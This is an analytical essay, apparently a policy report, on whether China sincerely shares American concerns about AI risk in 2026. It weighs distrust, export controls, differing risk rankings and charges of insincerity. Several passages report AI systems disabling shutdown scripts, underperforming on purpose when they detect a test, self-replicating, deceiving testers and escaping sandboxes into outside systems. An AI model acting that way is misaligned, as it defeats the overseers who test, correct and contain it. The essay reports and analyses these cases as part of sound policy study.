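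A Chinese reader can find support for the suspicion in American publications. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in the week of Trump's visit to Beijing, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* summarises proposals from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, including one to extend the US lead to gain "leverage in international negotiations". The United States also held a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months after the Geneva talks without inviting China, according to Geopolitechs.

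Chinese scholars also suspect the American companies that call for caution. On 4 June, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their own successors, and called for a way to slow or pause development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Yao Xu and four colleagues, points out that the company had filed to sell shares to the public three days earlier. They argue that its warnings also advertise its technology to investors, and that a pause would protect its lead. They draw much of their case from Americans, citing David Sacks, a Trump adviser who accused Anthropic of trying to suppress cheaper competitors, and Sam Altman, who called its approach "fear-based marketing".

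### The exchange over Amodei's essay

Suspicion of companies and suspicion of Washington merged in September. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei argued that a coordinated strategy would give companies time to make their models safe while keeping the American lead.

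Amodei wanted Washington to keep its limits on chip sales to China. He also called for tougher action against chip smugglers and against Chinese companies that use foreign data centres remotely. The timing made a friendly reception less likely, because a few days earlier three US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. The Chinese Commerce Ministry had called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, Castillo and Chan reported.

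The Foreign Ministry replied on Monday with Guo's warning against fearmongering. The Commerce Ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry was treating a chief executive's opinion as government policy, although the US government had spent months in disputes with his company.

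Liu Shaoshan, a researcher at the Shenzhen Institute, gave the Global Times a reason for treating them alike. Once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

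President Trump also attacked the idea of slowing down, but he thought it would help China, while Chinese commentators thought Amodei's version would help America. That Monday, he called the danger of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

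American companies could have carried out the first two steps in Amodei's essay without China. The third had no terms yet, and Amodei addressed it to Washington and other democratic governments. The only measures in the essay that would have affected China at once were the restrictions on chips and computing power. The Chinese replies attacked these restrictions and the essay's description of China as a danger. Guo did not say whether China would slow down if American laboratories did, and no government had asked him that question.

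Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on Wednesday that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China at the weekend's talks. Ten days later, China publicly accepted the incident channel. Anyone who had taken the reaction to Amodei as China's answer to cooperation on AI safety would have wrongly predicted that China would reject the channel.

### When an equal slowdown helps the leader

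Some of the suspicion arises because a limit that binds both countries equally can preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the best American models are 12 points ahead on a scale of ability and improve by 2 points a month, while Chinese models improve by 3. China will catch up in 12 months. If both countries halve their pace, China will need 24 months, and if both stop, it will never catch up. Trump's fear is also correct under these assumptions, because if only the United States halves its pace, China will catch up in 6 months.

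The result changes if the US lead is growing, because an equal slowdown helps whichever country is improving more slowly. If American models improve by 3 points a month and Chinese ones by 2, the gap grows from 12 points to 24 in a year, but only to 18 if both countries halve their pace.

In May, most estimates suggested that China was gaining. Geopolitechs cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models were about seven months behind on average. But Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. If this faster progress most benefits the country with the best models, China has more reason to want a slowdown than its commentators admit.

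The form of the limit matters too. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. An immediate halt would keep it there, whereas a ceiling somewhat above the best current models would let China catch up. If Chinese officials rejected a halt but were willing to discuss a ceiling, their objection to the halt would probably be about the American lead.

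### Reactive devaluation

People may value even a harmless proposal less because an adversary made it, a tendency called reactive devaluation. In an early study, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. Of those told it came from President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed analysts and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

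In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) ran three studies on a conflict in which the participants had much more at stake. In one, Israeli Jews read a peace plan that their own government had written. They rated the same text less favourably when told it was Palestinian than when told it was Israeli.

In another of the studies, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed that the other side had written it. The researchers also asked about a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government. Arabs and Jewish hawks thought it bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks were on the same side as the government but evidently had their own reasons to distrust it. In the last study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret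 a plan's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. In AI, "joint testing" may likewise sound like a safety measure when a neutral scientist suggests it and like spying when Washington does.

Some discounting of this kind is sensible. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010), another study of Israeli opinion, notes that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful information. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials think an American plan has a 50% chance of harming China, and that the United States would propose it with 90% probability if it were harmful and 50% if it were harmless. The proposal then raises their estimate to 64%. This discount should shrink as Chinese experts work out what the plan would do, and if it persists once they know, it is closer to prejudice.

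Nobody can run these experiments on governments, and there are good reasons not to apply the results to them directly. The participants gave opinions but made no decisions, whereas a government has specialists who can study a text for months and ask for changes. But a few individuals make the final decision in Beijing, and they may share the participants' bias.

Public opinion could add to these doubts. *Concessions for Concessions' Sake* describes a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Jewish Israelis judged a peace settlement. The terms stayed the same, but at least under some conditions, approval depended strongly on whether the researchers presented the outcome as a defeat for the Israeli or the Palestinian side. Chinese leaders care about looking defeated even though they do not face elections.

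The diplomatic record suggests that any reactive devaluation in Beijing, meaning a tendency to discount proposals because a rival made them, is limited. China co-sponsored an American-drafted resolution at the UN and accepted Bessent's proposal within a week, though the bias may have made those decisions harder.

### Export controls as a reason for distrust

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research organisation, asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation on the safety of the most advanced AI would look like if Washington restricts China's access to the computing power behind it. These restrictions already slow Chinese developers, and a jointly agreed limit on training would slow them further.

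American officials have had mixed success in keeping AI talks separate from trade and export controls. The New York session in September excluded chip export controls, but it took place inside the trade talks, where the two governments also discussed tariff cuts and investment, according to the Global Times. Xiao had asked that month for no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington nonetheless tightened its export controls days before the Shenzhen summit of 19 November.

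The United States has also used export controls for safety, such as in June, when it ordered restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Yao and colleagues remarked drily that perhaps Trump and his commerce secretary had read the company's call for a pause and decided to act. To a Chinese observer, the order was an American safety measure that consisted of excluding foreigners.

Yet the controls are weak evidence that American concern about safety is insincere. A United States that sincerely feared advanced AI would probably also restrict a rival's access to it, as Amodei wants to do. If the chance that it would keep the controls is 80% when its concern is sincere and 90% when it is a pretext, the controls raise the probability of a pretext only from 50% to 53%. The controls do show that Washington wants to stay ahead. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that an American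 safety proposal will try to protect that lead, but not that this is its only purpose.

### Is the suspicion a bargaining pose?

An American negotiator might suspect that Chinese officials know all this and complain because it is useful. Talk of hegemony does Beijing no harm, puts Washington on the defensive and may win a concession. Such complaints have also been a poor guide to what China does. China agreed to the AI dialogue three weeks after Guo demanded an end to "technological coercion", and confirmed the incident channel twelve days after the Commerce Ministry attacked American hegemony.

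The suspicion is probably at least partly sincere, however, because Chinese experts express it in some detail where it has little bargaining value. Geopolitechs reports two worries that selling chips to China would not remove. One is that joint tests of models could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. The other is that if China accepted a limit, a later Congress or president could abandon the agreement and use China's record under it as evidence that China was "non-compliant". This second fear is plausible, since Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. Still, these experts know that Americans are listening, and their views may reach Washington as they intend.

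Whether Beijing is only bargaining or distrusts US motives affects what Washington should do. Salib argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat could work against a government that is only bargaining, but a government that already believes American safety proposals are meant to contain it would see the threat as proof.

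China's quick acceptance of the incident channel suggests that its distrust is genuine but selective. The channel exposes almost nothing while the reportable incidents remain undefined, and China can stop using it at any time. Distrust would matter much more for an agreement that opened Chinese laboratories to outsiders or slowed their work.

### What real distrust predicts

A government that distrusts the United States and one that only pretends to may both refuse a proposal, but they should ask for different things. Chinese officials who really expect the United States to cheat should want to know how anyone could check that American laboratories are keeping to a limit. Yao and colleagues take this problem seriously, pointing out that inspectors can look for missile silos, while a company can train a model covertly in a private data centre. They add that the Pentagon has arranged for eight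 American technology companies to put their AI on its classified networks, which makes outside checks even harder.

The fear of spying complicates this prediction. Thorough verification may require access to a model's training data, code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Chinese experts told Geopolitechs that such access would cross a red line, but that promises would be hard to enforce without it. China might therefore refuse inspectors because it distrusts the US or because it intends to cheat. If distrust were the reason, China would show interest in methods that confirm compliance while revealing little about the model.

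To find out whether distrust explains China's non-response, the Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. If Chinese negotiators suggest changes to protect company secrets, that supports the distrust explanation. Fear of spying is a weak explanation if they refuse to discuss even methods that expose almost nothing.

If China distrusts US motives, it is also likely to demand that both countries' laboratories be equally open to inspection. Amodei has promised to give access to evaluators such as METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, but that will not reassure anyone in Beijing who thinks that American institutions serve American interests. China might instead ask for Chinese or neutral evaluators in American laboratories. Such access would also be useful to Chinese intelligence, so the request alone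 would be weak evidence of distrust. It would be stronger evidence if China offered to admit the same evaluators to its own laboratories.

The complaint that Washington should regulate its own companies first can also be tested. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. If Congress passed a law binding American developers, Chinese officials whose doubts were real should become more willing to discuss matching limits. Because they also doubt that American commitments last, they would probably still prefer obligations that both countries take on in small steps and that either can suspend if the other stops complying.

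If China distrusts the United States, it should be more willing to accept the same proposal from someone else. In Stillinger's study, the disarmament plan was far more popular when it was attributed to unnamed analysts than when it was attributed to Gorbachev. A fair test would compare China's responses to identically worded proposals from the United States and from a sponsor that Chinese officials do not regard as acting for Washington. The two texts on military AI at The Hague in 2023 differed too much in content for this comparison.

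Xiao's September article contains a small example of this preference. She suggested organising the dialogue around the risk categories that an international group of experts used in the International AI Safety Report. American experts also want several of the measures she listed under those categories, including incident reporting and testing before release.

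## A different reading of the risk

Two governments can recognize the same AI risks and disagree about which matter most. If Beijing thinks an American proposal addresses an unlikely danger, it can decline in good faith and without suspecting a trick.

### How a sincere government can say no

Suppose a government accepts a proposal if p × H × r > C, where p is the probability of a disaster, H is the harm it would do, r is the share of the risk the proposal would remove, and C is what the government would have to give up. For an AI system that escapes human control, let H be 1,000, r be 0.5 and C be 4. A government that puts p at 2% calculates a benefit of 10 and accepts. One that puts p at 0.5% calculates a benefit of 2.5 and declines, although both expect the same harm if the disaster happens. The second government could still accept a proposal on AI-assisted cyberattacks with the same r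 and C. If it thinks such an attack would do a tenth of the harm but has a 20% chance of happening, the benefit is again 10.

The two governments may also differ on C. A country that is behind in AI and counts on it for growth gives up more by accepting a limit. If C is 12 for such a country, it should decline even if it puts p at 2%.

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under China's industry ministry, published a proposed ranking of this kind, based on how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT rated the severity of losing control of a human-level AI as very high. But it considered this unlikely in the near term, so it made the risk a "medium-low priority" that deserves long-term monitoring. It gave higher priority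 to data leaks from chatbots, which are much less severe but already happen.

### What each side puts first

The American delegation in Geneva wanted to discuss the most extreme risks of the most capable models. By May 2026 Washington had a narrower aim. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The president dismissed talk of extinction as a hoax, so the loudest American warnings about losing control of AI now come from companies and researchers.

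Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that the core driver of Beijing's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Jobs matter to the party because unemployment threatens social stability. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a recent case in which a Hangzhou court ordered a company to compensate a worker it had dismissed after AI took over much of his work.

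Economic development ranks at least as high. In September 2026 TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which makes innovation the "first priority" and the prevention of risk the starting point and goal of governance. Putting innovation first makes it hard for any Chinese official to endorse a general slowdown.

The framework treats dependence on foreign technology as a danger in itself, warning that certain countries could cut off chips, software and services. Chinese officials also fear American models. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote on 13 September that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

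Chinese scholars who favour talks with Washington choose similar topics. In an essay of 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Cai Cuihong listed cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, critical infrastructure and loss of control in autonomous systems. Xiao Qian worried that one country could mistake a malfunction in another's AI for a deliberate attack. Neither proposed limits on how capable a model may become.

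### Extreme risk in official texts

Loss of human control has become more prominent in official Chinese writing every year since 2024. In the first edition of the framework, TC260 said only that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The second edition, in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. It also warned that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

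In the 2026 edition, TC260 says that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself, and that people should be alert to whether the technology will outrun human control. A box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation into real outside systems. TC260 also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk.

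China's leaders use more general terms. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence on a highway without working brakes. AI Safety in China notes that he also called AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, but he was speaking of unchecked competition between countries. In July 2026, Xi attended China's main AI conference for the first time and said that AI should always remain under human control.

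Collecting quotations can easily make this record look stronger than it is. For example, AI Safety in China reported that an expert committee at the World Internet Conference in November 2025 proposed international emergency procedures that included halting the deployment of dangerous models, but that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a useful source of dated statements, but MIRI, the American institute that compiled it, campaigns against building superintelligence and, as the title indicates, was looking for promising ones.

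### What developers have to do

Chinese law places more duties on AI companies than American federal law does. Services have had to register their algorithms since 2022. According to Geopolitechs, by 2024 companies were also used to obligations on watermarking, the legality of training data and safety evaluation, so some Chinese experts thought their country was ahead of the United States in regulating AI. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a 2026 regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors.

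The duties concerning extreme risk are much lighter. Under guidelines from May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers may commission outside safety assessments. The framework is not binding, although the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can judge companies against it.

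In December 2024, CAICT also drafted a set of voluntary safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed by January 2026. Eighteen had published what they were doing to keep them, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance.

Nobody in China appears to have clear legal power to stop a dangerous AI project. Zhou Hui, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council should be able to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. His proposal suggests that the law does not already clearly allow this.

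### What Chinese laboratories test for

The best evidence that some Chinese institutions take extreme risk seriously is that they test for it. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests.

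For each danger, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which developers should suspend work or deployment. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception and self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

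American companies test for the same kinds of danger, and Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his own company's. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), narrows the list to five dangers and studies how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools.

Other Chinese researchers have been more alarmed. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University gave two openly available models the means to copy themselves, and reported that one succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The team considered this a red line that AI had already crossed, but the Shanghai researchers, who tested more models half a year later, did not. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has since published its own test suite for frontier risks, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and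 colleagues, 2026).

CAICT's tests address concerns closer to those of an industry regulator. CAICT assessed 15 openly available coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time.

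But these evaluations are unusual in China. CAICT itself observed that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks, while Chinese ones check mainly whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. The main industry benchmark covers content, data and ethics. So a Chinese diplomat who asks the ministries what "testing" involves may hear mostly about illegal content, while an American who uses the word means checking for dangerous abilities.

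### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, which usually means protection from accidents, and security, which usually means protection from enemies, so translators have to choose one or give both. TC260 calls its document a "Safety" framework in English, but CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* calls the second edition a "Security" framework. When a senior security official used a common slogan about technology in 2025, AI Safety in China translated it as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" to keep both meanings.

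This ambiguity affects what counts as a change of subject. In the 2026 framework, TC260 lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain *anquan* risk, in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers. The chapter's official English heading is "Inherent safety risks of AI". By that classification, a Chinese delegate who answers a question about AI safety by complaining about chip restrictions is still on topic, though an American would hear a demand for a concession.

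The two sides came to Geneva expecting different conversations. The ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", may have contributed, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Both governments employ people who know both languages, and speakers can make the meaning clear with compounds such as *guojia anquan* (national security). A delegation can also find the ambiguity useful.

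Other terms are also misleading. Most American specialists use "existential risk" to mean a risk that could end humanity or ruin its future, and they often have uncontrolled AI in mind. Geopolitechs defined the term in its commentary on Geneva as the use of AI to control or make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. "Loss of control" can mean an AI that seeks power, an office agent that deletes the wrong files, or, in the second edition of the framework, the spread of knowledge about weapons. An analyst who counts how often the phrase appears in Chinese documents will therefore overestimate agreement with American fears. Xiao's list of narrow measures for the two governments sensibly included a dialogue on terminology.

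### Selective response

If Beijing declines proposals because it ranks the dangers differently, it should engage on the risks it ranks high and show little interest in the others. Its domestic policy should reflect the same priorities.

| Danger | Conduct at home | Response abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and misbehaving agents | Guidelines for agents, tests of coding models | Accepted the incident channel |
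| Chemical weapons | Advice to keep sensitive data out of training, a warning in the 2025 arms control white paper | Co-hosted a workshop with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| AI that escapes human control | A principle in the framework, research, few binding duties | General statements by Xi, no specific limit |
| Too rapid progress in AI | Innovation as first priority | Rejected the companies' calls to slow down |

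The rows match fairly well, though the last one concerns an appeal by companies rather than an offer by the US government. The explanation also accounts for why the 2026 talks produced more than the 2024 talks, because Bessent's concern about criminals and terrorists was closer to China's own priorities than the earlier discussion of the most extreme risks.

This explanation works much less well for military AI. China's white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of weapons, and Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the UN, warned in September 2026 that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation and an arms race. A government that says it ranks this danger high should have found the Seoul text or the nuclear pledge attractive, so something other than the ranking must explain why China held back.

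The reasoning can also become circular. The second edition of the framework covers nearly thirty risks, so an analyst can find a passage to fit almost any Chinese answer. It is better to work out the ranking from binding rules, enforcement and spending before looking at China's response.

Selectivity alone does not prove sincerity, because an insincere government would also be selective, choosing whatever demanded least. A government with its own ranking of dangers would tend to ignore a proposal that demands little but addresses a danger it ranks low, and to seriously consider one that demands much but addresses a danger it ranks high. An insincere government would do the reverse. The incident channel demanded little and dealt with dangers that Beijing ranks high, so it is consistent with both sincerity and insincerity.

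### The objection that the rules protect the party

Critics reply that China's domestic rules are poor evidence of concern about catastrophe, because their main purpose is to keep the Communist Party in control of information. They argue that Beijing writes about threats to humanity without regulating them. Much of the record supports them. AI Safety in China noted that the country's first national standards on AI security, whose final versions appeared in 2025, dealt with current harms and not emerging frontier risks. It also reported that a later standard on emergency response mentioned frontier risks only briefly, and that the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new requirements.

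Sheehan and Singer's analysis suggests that an AI that escapes human control would also escape the party's control. A ruling party that wants to control everything therefore has a selfish reason to fear such a system, which a rival would find more credible than a noble one. They also think the framework was written mainly for readers in China. The internet regulator released the 2025 edition during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week and would have been a better venue for propaganda.

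The rules on content have also given China a register of algorithms, a habit of testing before release and a fast standards committee, TC260, all of which it could use for other dangers. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within a year. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says that Beijing shifted its attention this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

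The reply partly succeeds, because it makes it plausible that Beijing is sincerely worried about losing control of AI and shows that it could act on that worry quickly. But a government with that worry could supervise its own companies more closely without giving Washington any say. China's domestic record is therefore better evidence that Beijing is worried than that it would accept a joint limit.

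### A new reading or a new tactic

China's assessment of the risk may be changing. In November 2025, CAICT rated loss of control as a medium-low priority. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and according to ChinaFile, Chinese officials asked for access to it but did not get it. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around restrictions in a British government test environment, so Beijing could no longer treat the problem as purely American.

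If these events changed minds in Beijing, the change should show in places foreigners rarely look and apply to Chinese models as well as American ones. CAICT would move loss of control up its ranking, and TC260 would turn the framework's warnings into mandatory tests. If Beijing had changed only its tactics, officials would talk more about catastrophic risk in the weeks before a summit, mostly in statements meant for foreigners, and would link the subject to chips. They would lose interest once they had won a concession or failed to get one.

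The evidence so far leans towards a changed reading. TC260 released the third framework on 14 September, the day the Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering and six days before Bessent proposed the incident channel. At about 130 pages in two languages, it must have taken months to prepare, so it was not a response to either. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that week that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assumed. Chen Yixin's article is more ambiguous, because a minister who warns about American models may only want a bigger budget or a Chinese equivalent.

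Chinese companies have started to change their conduct too. In September and October, AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Z.AI and Concordia AI then published a risk management framework for models whose weights anyone can download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, judges that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary. Some of these changes may be commercially motivated, since customers abroad also want safe products.

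Open weights would be a harder test of how Beijing sees the risk, because open releases help Chinese companies compensate for inferior chips and win users around the world. TC260 acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from such models and that developers cannot fix every copy afterwards. If Beijing, without any American request, banned the release of weights for models that failed an evaluation for dangerous abilities, that would be strong evidence that it had come to see the risk differently. A rule that withheld the weights only from foreigners would look more like ordinary competition.

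## Insincerity, and how a presumption of it can harden

Explanations based on delay, face, distrust or a different ranking of dangers all assume that Chinese officials mean what they say about AI risk. But some American analysts, including one who ran US AI policy towards China, think Beijing talks about safety mainly to gain technology or time.

### McGuire's argument

Chris McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, that China would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He had led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He accepts that the two countries share an interest, since a terrorist could use AI to build a biological weapon that threatens both. But he argues that Beijing is much more afraid of falling further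 behind the United States. He put China's lag at eight months, which Beijing believes it can make up. He therefore expects China to refuse any limit that slows it down and to use a safety dialogue to ask for the technology it lacks.

McGuire expects China to treat an AI agreement as arms control, which it has long distrusted. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Within nine months of that crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He thinks that even if China accepted a limit on AI, nobody could verify it and China would probably not keep it. In his view, the Lima pledge sets no precedent,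 because the two countries would not give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

McGuire's remedy is "maximum pressure". He wants Washington to tighten export controls until the US lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then fear American models enough to want limits on them, and fear detection enough to comply. So he thinks China is capable of good faith but has no reason for it at present.

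Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete* (2024) is harsher. It is a commentary by Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. They predict that Beijing will pretend to cooperate on AI safety in exchange for American technology, sign agreements that hold the United States back, break them, and then ask for more concessions in return for future compliance. If they are right, China signing an agreement would be no more reassuring than China refusing to sign one.

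They base this on four precedents. After China chose a Westinghouse reactor design in 2006, entities tied to its government stole the company's technical data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea but, according to the G7 and others, kept helping banned petroleum reach the country. It withheld information early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It also made climate pledges while building coal plants at a record pace.

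Only the North Korean case clearly involves breaking a limit that China had voted for. The theft from Westinghouse is a good reason to guard technology in any joint project, but it doesn't show how China treats a promise of restraint. China's pledge that its emissions would peak before 2030 left it free to build coal plants in the meantime.

### Refusing, pretending and cheating

People who argue that China is insincere often merge the claims that it will not accept real limits on its AI, that it only pretends to worry about the risks, and that it would sign a limit and then break it. But a government that is frightened of AI may still refuse a limit that would leave it in second place, and one that doesn't care about the risk may keep an agreement because getting caught would be worse than complying. McGuire argues that China is unwilling to accept limits and would probably cheat, but he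 doesn't claim that its concern is entirely fake.

An open refusal is evidence only of unwillingness. When China declined to sign in Seoul, it showed that it did not want to be bound by that text at that time. The refusal revealed very little about whether China's concern was real. If anything, it is slight evidence against an intention to cheat, because a government that planned to cheat on an agreement would first have to sign it.

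Merging the claims also makes the harsher ones look more probable than they are. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that China will accept no limits and, if so, a 40% chance that it is also faking its concern. The probability that both are true is then 28%. The analyst can be confident that China will refuse limits and still think its concern is probably real.

Americans can hold the same position they find suspicious in Beijing. In *AI Dialogue with China*, R Street advises Washington to keep talking about AI risk but avoid enforceable limits, because a rival could use them to catch up or overtake. It cites Japan, which left the interwar naval treaties and built freely while the other signatories' fleets were still designed around the limits. Nobody would conclude from this that R Street is lying about its interest in dialogue, and a Chinese strategist could make the same case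 for avoiding limits.

### Geneva and the arms control record

McGuire's main evidence that China wants technology is that Chinese officials in Geneva complained about chip controls in 2024. He was responsible for the policy, so his account of what they said deserves weight. It is weaker evidence of their reasons, since officials who distrusted American motives, or who were only raising standing grievances, would have complained too.

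McGuire recommended keeping export controls off the agenda, which also tests whether China stays interested when chips are not on offer. China did stay interested in September 2026, when it accepted the incident channel days after the New York talks. If it had wanted only technology, it would have had little reason to accept, unless it hoped that goodwill would help it get technology later.

China also accepted the channel without a shock on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, although that summer's AI escapes may have served as a milder one. But the channel doesn't limit what China can build, so McGuire's central claim, that Beijing will refuse limits that keep it behind, remains untested.

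His point about arms control combines two claims, that China is reluctant to sign agreements and that it complies poorly with the ones it signs. China has indeed refused for years to negotiate limits on its nuclear forces with the United States, arguing that the American arsenal is several times larger. Distrust explains this refusal at least as well as bad faith does, since a limit agreed now could preserve the American advantage. The Chinese government also openly describes arms control as a struggle, so it is not pretending to like it.

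The compliance record is more relevant, because it bears on cheating. McGuire calls it poor without giving examples, but there are several to consider:

- In the early 1990s, China promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports. The United States imposed sanctions in 1993 because it concluded that China had since sent missile parts to Pakistan.
- In 1997, China promised to end nuclear cooperation with Iran after completing two small projects, and by most accounts it largely kept its word.
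- China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and has announced no test since, though American officials have accused it of secret low-yield tests.
- In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by late 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement.

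This record is mixed, and most of the accusations come from American officials. The 2015 agreement is the closest precedent for a limit on AI, because cheating was valuable and hard to prove. It therefore gives McGuire's forecast some support. But the promise seems to have had an effect for a year or two before it broke down as relations worsened, so China seems more likely to have changed its mind than to have intended to cheat from the start. The practical result may be the same for an American negotiator, but inspections and penalties can influence a government that keeps its promises when doing so benefits it.

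### The distillation dispute

The newest evidence concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take American AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a detailed technical advisory.

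The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies behind the advisory claimed that Moonshot had extracted millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. They described fake accounts and a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

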